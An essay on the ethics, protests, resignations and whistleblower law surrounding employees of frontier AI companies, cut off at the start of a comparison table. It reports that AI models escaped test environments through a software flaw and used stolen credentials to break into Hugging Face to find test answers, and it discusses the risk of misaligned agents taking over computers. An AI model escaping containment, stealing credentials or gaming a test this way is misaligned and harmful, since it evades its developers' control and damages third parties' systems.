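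In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have more than 9,000 staff, so at most about one in seven frontier-company employees signed. Some of the rest presumably agreed but kept quiet, and others may not take the subject seriously.

If Marks is right about senior staff, working at Anthropic doesn't generally make people less afraid. Senior staff may be more worried because they see unreleased models, or because the company's earliest recruits were already the most worried when they joined. But critics like Elmore could still be right that the job changes what people do about their fears. Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observed that most people who publish warnings about AI then go back to building more powerful AI.

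### Large benefits and small risks

The simplest defence of the work is that AI will do an enormous amount of good. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, AI could save more lives than any previous technology, and there is a strong case for counting the people who would die during a delay. Amodei's prediction would look wrong if AI became much better than human biologists and, a decade later, people were still dying of cancer and heart disease at about the same rate.

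The best objection is that the benefits are real but could come a little later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, concluded that the medical and economic benefits of AI did not justify the current risk of building superintelligence. He thought that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years for safety research to improve.

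A rough calculation supports him. About 60 million people die each year, out of more than 8 billion. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, but reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. It is less clear whether a delay would reduce the risk that much. 80,000 Hours points out that computer chips might continue to accumulate during a delay, so that AI would improve faster, and more dangerously, afterwards.

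Others in the industry think the risk is far too small to justify any delay. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has argued that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Someone who sincerely believes this isn't knowingly working on a net-harmful product, even if they're wrong.

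LeCun's view depends on problems appearing while they are still small enough to fix. An AI system that people could not bring back under control would disprove this, but by then it might be too late. There has been some weaker evidence against his view. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked. LeCun's supporters can reply that engineers discovered the problem before it did much damage, which is how gradual correction is supposed to work.

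Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone means 80 million deaths on average, so showing that he exaggerates isn't enough to defend the work. To dismiss the risk, a developer needs to be confident that it is tiny, and researchers who disagree this much can't easily justify that confidence.

### Better us than them

Carlsmith thought the only kind of argument that could justify trying to build superintelligence was that someone else will otherwise build it. This is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. Some developers don't believe in the danger and wouldn't stop if Anthropic stopped. If a company that cares about safety leaves, it loses its influence over how other companies and governments handle the technology, and the most reckless developers face less competition. Carlsmith felt worse about the industry when imagining it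 without Anthropic.

This argument assumes that rivals would probably reach the same point about as soon without the company, and that the company is more careful than they are. The first assumption would be false if the company's progress had pushed rivals to go faster, and the second if the company released dangerous models about as readily as they do.

The industry's history is the best reason to doubt the first premise. Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first, so he helped found OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust it and founded Anthropic. Each group may have been more careful than the one it feared, but Google now had two more rivals. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself, which is the development Hubinger fears most.

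Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company wins the AI race and 10 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15 percent. But if the extra competition makes both companies cut corners and raises the risk by more than 5 percentage points, joining has made things worse. Nobody knows the real figures, and Carlsmith admits he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm.

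Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 even though he saw a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future and said no private company should be able to impose such a risk. One reader said his post about the move read like a full justification for *not* working there. But Carlsmith thought his own work could do good even if Anthropic as a whole did harm.

### Working on safety from inside

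Some safety staff think their research can be done properly only at a frontier company. Researchers there can study stronger models than outsiders can, with more computing power and colleagues who know how the models were trained. If dangerous behaviour appears first in the most capable systems, some researchers need to work where those systems are built to notice it. Marks says he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make human extinction less likely.

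This justification would fail if outsiders could do equally good work, and some do get access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and saw data that almost no other outsider had seen, according to 80,000 Hours. But Anthropic decided how long METR could stay and redacted much of METR's report. Employees may see more than outsiders, but they also have more reason to protect the company.

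The more serious objection is that safety research can also speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. This made models easier to control and chatbots useful enough to sell. 80,000 Hours concedes that the method has arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk overall. A researcher who relies on this justification should be able to name a danger that their work has reduced, not just a model it has improved.

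Other employees hope to change what the company does. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Someone in that job might influence how an AI system treats many millions of people. Insiders can sometimes influence other companies too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's 2023 policy on when a model is too dangerous to train or release, apparently following its example. OpenAI employees have objected to their company's political activities and obtained what 80,000 Hours calls "meaningful clarifications and commitments."

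These successes probably cost the companies little. The justification would be false if managers repeatedly refused to listen when safety was expensive. OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on superintelligence, but the team reportedly didn't get it, and several senior members left in 2024. Carlsmith himself distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, and the first reader to comment asked what conditions would make that a good idea. The question was a good one because an employee who names the conditions in advance will find it harder to change them later.

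### The November 2023 letter

Employees acting together have much more power than one safety researcher. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, a board member who had voted to fire Altman, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, with a mostly new board.

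OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. They had been waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. But OpenAI had about doubled its staff in 2023, and the newest employees probably had few or no shares to sell. Nearly everyone signed the letter, so the pending sale can't explain every signature, although all the staff would have lost out if the company had collapsed.

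They also had respectable reasons for signing. The board had given them almost no explanation, and many liked and trusted Altman. Someone who believed OpenAI was the company most likely to develop AI safely could reasonably think the directors were about to destroy it. Others may have signed because everyone around them was signing. We can't tell from the letter how many people had each motive.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with its leader against the board. In Hirschman's terms, they used the threat of exit to give their protest force, and the threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. But OpenAI had a non-profit board so that someone could put its mission ahead of its business, and 80,000 Hours points out that at Microsoft the staff would no longer have been bound by that mission.

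The episode weakens the claim that employees can't influence a frontier company, but it gives little reason to hope that they will one day make one slow down. Anthropic has its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors and have no financial interest in the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. In a future dispute over a dangerous but profitable model, those employees' votes would affect the value of their own shares.

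## Protest, resignation and whistleblowing at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

AI employees who objected to what their companies were doing have usually had much less power than the OpenAI staff who threatened to quit in November 2023 because they wanted their chief executive back.

### Google and the Pentagon

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 employees, roughly one in 20, eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned.

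Google gave the protesters much of what they wanted. In June it told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons. The protest almost certainly caused this, since managers had defended the contract until the backlash began. The concession was also cheap. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though managers hoped for much more, and Google's parent company had revenue of more than $110 billion the year before.

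The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Losing Google may have slowed the programme for a while, but the refusal mainly changed who did the work, in line with the replaceability argument. Google removed its promise about weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in developing AI, including for national security.

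In April 2026 hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed another letter to Pichai, according to its organisers, asking him to refuse to supply Google's AI for classified military work. Bloomberg Law's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes." They were in a weaker position than the Maven protesters, because Google no longer had a rule against weapons work that they could cite. They also had to object before the classified work began, because after that most of them would never learn how the Pentagon was using the models.

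### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign when he left in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said this was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

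The news site Vox revealed the agreements that May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity back, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The law had given him very little protection, and the company backed down because of the publicity.

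The affair also changed how outsiders should interpret earlier departures. Former OpenAI staff rarely criticised the company before May 2024, but those who had signed non-disparagement agreements would have kept quiet whether or not they were worried, so their silence was almost no evidence of what they thought.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to support open criticism by staff, and to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. That last request resembles De George's rule that engineers may go public once they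 have exhausted their company's internal channels. California later required the largest AI developers to set up anonymous internal channels, but it's unclear how much the letter contributed.

### A dismissal and two resignations in early 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the discrimination allegation.

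The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because a safety executive's job is to raise objections and almost any dismissal would come soon after one. But a company that wanted to get rid of a critic would probably give another reason. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence behind OpenAI's accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that everyone still at the company can see how hard retaliation is to prove. Colleagues who suspect that she was punished may keep quiet even if she wasn't.

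Two researchers resigned publicly within a few days of each other that February. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI. He wrote that he had constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most", and said he planned to study poetry. The letter was vague about what he wanted Anthropic to do differently.

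Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a much more specific complaint when she announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users had confided a great deal in the chatbot, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected the income to create "strong incentives to override its own rules." Her warning is useful because outsiders can check in a few years whether OpenAI has kept its promises.

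OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Tech Brew doubted that anyone would stop the industry by warning vaguely of the danger and then disappearing. That criticism seems fair to Sharma's letter, but less fair to Hitzig's essay.

### Asking for a way to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into outside systems.

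On 28 July, between the two announcements, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to create them. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number of signers later passed 1,300.

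The statement didn't ask any company to slow down. A policy expert who had talked to many of the signers said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. They reasoned that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals, so each company needed a way to verify that the others were slowing down too.

Most signers probably risked nothing. An Anthropic engineer could hardly get into trouble for signing a statement that the chief executive had also signed. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of how strongly people felt than the Maven resignations were. But a low-risk protest can attract people who would never join a riskier one, and each signer learned that more than a thousand others in the industry had similar worries.

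### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He explained his resignation in seven posts on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives."

He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, Nolan reports, while Anthropic's staff understood the risk but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. His objection to Anthropic was therefore to the "better us than them" argument. He urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions rather than quietly keep working on the grounds that "it's happening anyway".

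Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon told Axios he left two months before his equity would have vested. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so he probably gave up a lot of money. Someone who didn't believe the warning would have been unlikely to do that, so his decision is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right about the danger.

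Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed much of what he said. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Amodei and Coxon seem to have disagreed more about whether Anthropic should continue building AI than about how dangerous it was.

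### Did his resignation change anything?

Much happened in the weeks after Coxon resigned, but he should not be credited with all of it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records most of the September events in this table.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI, then Anthropic, disclose that their models broke into outside systems |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
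| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist says he favours voluntary steps to slow down, and binding rules |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident; OpenAI says it is pressing for mandatory national safety rules |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down, and Altman agrees |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
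| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord with President Trump |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model |

Coxon clearly affected what politicians said. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, found that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that those reacting included some who rarely spoke about the subject. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Some wanted a "kill switch" in every AI system, while Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

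Coxon's effect on what politicians did is much harder to show. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto one bill. Senator Ted Cruz said that week that he was working on a bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". California's governor signed two bills on independent AI evaluators and auditors the day after Coxon resigned, but the state legislature had already passed them.

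Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Later in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

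The summer's break-ins explain the companies' behaviour better than the resignation does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned systems might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

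Amodei would probably have written a similar essay if Coxon had not resigned, though the resignation may have affected when he published it and perhaps how forcefully he wrote it. A chief executive has an obvious motive not to credit an employee who has just quit in protest, but Amodei had signed the July statement six weeks before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a slower pace two days before. The essay also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which would have been hard to arrange in four days.

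Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is a rough comparison. He also warned that his company was neglecting safety, but his announcement got about one twenty-eighth as many views as Coxon's, by paddo's count, and no company stopped training a model in response. By the time Coxon resigned, the public had already read about AI systems breaking into real companies, and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed much of what he wrote. Without these things, he might have had little more effect than Leike. But the break-ins alone hadn't led dozens of members of Congress to speak up in August, so Coxon seems to have made a technical story political.

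The White House accord of 29 September did even less to address his complaint. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These commitments could make the companies more careful, but they are voluntary, and none limits how fast the companies race.

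A coordinated slowdown might also be illegal. In September four paying chatbot users filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down. The case may fail, but it gives companies a reason to wait for governments to act.

### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make it work. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

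The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this was slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If its staff spend the six weeks finding better ways to train models, the next model will start training later but improve faster.

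Both Amodei and Lifland could be right. Six weeks may cost Anthropic a lot of money and still postpone the danger by only about a twentieth of that time. Lifland was more impressed that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. He expected this to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company did it the whole time AI was taking over the research. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and they leave out any benefit from better security or from other companies copying Anthropic.

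The delay came almost three months after Coxon resigned, and Amodei did not connect the two when he explained it. He also still disagreed with Coxon about the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He did describe a way for recruits to influence the companies they turn down. He asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell those companies so, and says the companies then usually become much more interested in the practice.

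### Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees had also warned their managers about weak oversight of model testing. *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that executives had dismissed these warnings to keep releases on schedule.

Two days later OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). All three had often posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). OpenAI said it had not fired them for reporting safety problems (第一财经, *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职*, 2026, in Chinese).

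That is the company's account, and it may be accurate. AI companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret, since a description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. But sharing confidential material with outside evaluators could also be the most useful thing a worried employee can do. Whether someone mishandled information or reported a danger therefore depends on what the material was.

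David Robinson left OpenAI around the same time, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". There was no reported connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

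Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. One advantage of this method is that millions of users find faults that no test would reveal. But Robinson argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. If he is right, this counts against Yann LeCun's view that engineers will make AI safe gradually.

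Robinson wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was continually strengthening its safety and security practices. The company had paused training its most capable models a week before his essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused the pause.

### Why the law misses legal dangers

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report a violation. These laws would protect an employee who reported that an AI company had hidden an accident it was legally required to disclose. If the company had followed every rule, they would not protect an employee who warned that its next model might escape human control, even though that warning may be more important and would come before anyone was hurt.

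The people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 complained that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. The complaint applies to older industries too. A tobacco chemist who knew that cigarettes killed people could not report their sale as a crime, because it was legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government. It's unclear whether the law would have protected that person from being fired. The main federal whistleblower law protects people who report dangers to the public, but only if they work for the government. Laws protecting employees of private companies mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

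California partly closed the gap in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a company the law covers can now report a violation to the authorities. Violations include misleading the public about catastrophic risks and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. Because SB 53 made such conduct illegal, employees can safely report more than before.

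SB 53 also protects people who report dangers even when no law has been broken, but only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson would probably have qualified, but Coxon, who trained models, probably wouldn't have. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, though companies often rely on them for safety testing.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. It doesn't cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to commit, however much damage the attack might do.

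This part of SB 53 covers reports that qualifying employees make to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list posting on X or sharing information with an independent safety organisation. So it wouldn't clearly have protected the three researchers OpenAI fired, even if they had been trying to expose a catastrophic danger.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about ten minutes of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A lawsuit could cost the company more. LawAI thinks a whistleblower could win damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the remedies as ambiguous and predicts long, expensive cases. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the protections.

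The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks protecting relatives is important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes public if the danger is imminent or the authorities fail to act.

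But the EU's whistleblower directive, too, protects reports of breaches of the law. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most powerful models, so neglecting such a risk can itself be a breach. However, the act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, so an employee worried about an unreleased model might not be protected. European law also offers little help to employees in California.

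The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and companies couldn't use contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, to the annual defence bill. Congress hadn't passed either version by August 2026.

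The word "specific" might still exclude many warnings AI employees have given. An engineer who reports that a particular model can get out of its test environment has a strong claim to protection, much stronger than that of an engineer who says the whole industry is racing towards superintelligence, even if the second danger is larger. A law that protected every opinion of the second kind would make it hard for companies to manage staff who disagreed with their strategy. Coxon's warning was general in this way, and he gave up his job and shares before making it.

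## Which lessons carry over to employees of AI companies

In 2025 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, and Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic on making its models more capable, argued online about whether AI company staff are morally better than tobacco company staff.

### Miller and Thomas disagree

Thomas thought working at an AI company required a smaller failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though AI could do much more damage. In his view, most AI staff were somewhere between ordinary people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying hard to help. They didn't believe their work would harm the world, so he thought it made little sense to judge them by their critics' estimates of the death toll.

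Miller replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. He thought AI staff felt morally superior mainly because the public had stigmatised tobacco for decades and had barely begun to stigmatise AI. He added that they couldn't claim ignorance, since most had heard the arguments about the danger and their own chief executives acknowledged it.

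Miller was mostly comparing how much harm was done, and Thomas was mostly comparing how much the people were to blame, so both could be right. A doctor who unknowingly gives a thousand patients a contaminated drug does more harm than a poisoner who kills one person, but is much less to blame.

People who accept the danger can't use that defence. Thomas thought there was about a 25 percent chance that his work was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful, but he did it because he believed that, on balance, it made a catastrophe less likely. If he is wrong, he can't say that nobody warned him. When another participant pressed him, he agreed that negligence or wilful ignorance might be the main moral failing of many AI staff, though he thought most people would fail in the same way.

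*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses deontological bars, which are rules against doing something even when it would have good consequences. The post mentions a poll that asked whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90 percent as brutal as their average colleague. Many people would refuse even if taking the job reduced the harm. But a camp guard knows what the camp is for, whereas many AI engineers sincerely think they are building something good.

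The fairest comparison for AI company employees is probably with tobacco chemists in 1955 rather than in 1985. By 1985 the chemists knew that cigarettes killed people, but in 1955 they already had good reason to suspect it and a duty to find out.

Miller also wanted people to shame AI staff openly. That might make them more expensive to hire, but the Zurich experiments suggest that the most conscientious employees would leave first. An OpenAI alignment researcher who joined the discussion said that comparisons with Nazis did not make him want to talk to the people making them.

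### Is the danger an industry story?

Some critics reject the assumption behind this argument. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else, and that journalists rarely ask where its experts' probabilities come from. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks the warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing, such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

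If these critics are right, AI companies are advertising an imaginary danger, whereas tobacco companies hid a real one. AI companies' staff would still have to answer for the harms their products cause now.

The critics are right that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, and that an estimate of 10 percent isn't a measurement. But this doesn't show that the risk is as low as one in a million. Self-interest also doesn't explain everyone's fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and he puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Axios reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that executives made their fears sound milder in the press than in private. If they were using those fears as marketing, they would presumably make them sound stronger in public.

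The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, takes a position between the two camps. He doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks it is dangerous to let agents with hacking tools and few safety checks run for days without supervision. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. If so, an engineer who wants to avoid doing harm could refuse that project without leaving the industry. The companies would probably dispute his revenue claim, since customers pay for agents that can work alone for a long time.

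### Working out the expected harm

Miller's figure of 8 million tobacco deaths a year is slightly old. WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) puts it at more than 7 million, including over 1.6 million non-smokers. Using Miller's figure, tobacco will kill about 80 million people in a decade. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people in the same decade means

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million

deaths on average, ten times as many. The two are equal when the chance of extinction is 1 percent.

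The average doesn't reflect that tobacco's deaths are nearly certain, while on this estimate there is a 90 percent chance that AI doesn't cause extinction. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and many people think their loss would be the worst part of extinction.

The chance could be much lower or higher than 10 percent. In a 2023 survey cited by *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15 percent, a figure from surveys of experts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) borrows an example from the AI Futures Project in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if companies go at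 full speed and 40 percent if they first have to make a documented case that each system is safe. If catastrophe meant that everyone died, the average death toll would be 6 billion at full speed and 3.2 billion with the safety requirement.

None of this counts the benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now instead of never increases life expectancy when

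(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. Even then, a 10 percent risk would be worth taking.

But hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research is reducing the risk, and his answer is usually less than ten years. He deliberately counts only people alive today, which makes waiting look worse than it would if he included future generations. His surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses the operation, but an AI company would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy young people who would rather wait until it is safer. Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, still calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances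 in *Full speed ahead*.

An employee also needs to know how much difference one person's refusal makes. Suppose 10,000 people, all contributing equally, would take five years to build superintelligence. Without one of them, the rest would need about four more hours. If the company partly fills the gap, so that the refusal removes only a quarter of one person's work, the delay is about one hour.

About 7,000 people die every hour, and in the most optimistic case superintelligence would have saved all of them. But delay could also save lives by reducing the risk of extinction. If a year's delay reduced that risk by one percentage point, an hour's delay would save about 9,000 lives on average, and refusing the job would do more good than harm. With a reduction of only half a point, the figure would fall to about 4,600, and refusing would do more harm than good.

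The answer for tobacco depends much less on guesswork. A marketer who raised world cigarette sales by one part in 100,000 would cause roughly 70 deaths a year, with no cures to offset them. An AI engineer's choice may matter far more than the marketer's, but it is much harder to tell whether it does good or harm. The calculation is simpler for people whose work mainly affects safety, because reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average.

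### Comparing the industries feature by feature

| Feature | Lesson from earlier industries | Situation at AI companies | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
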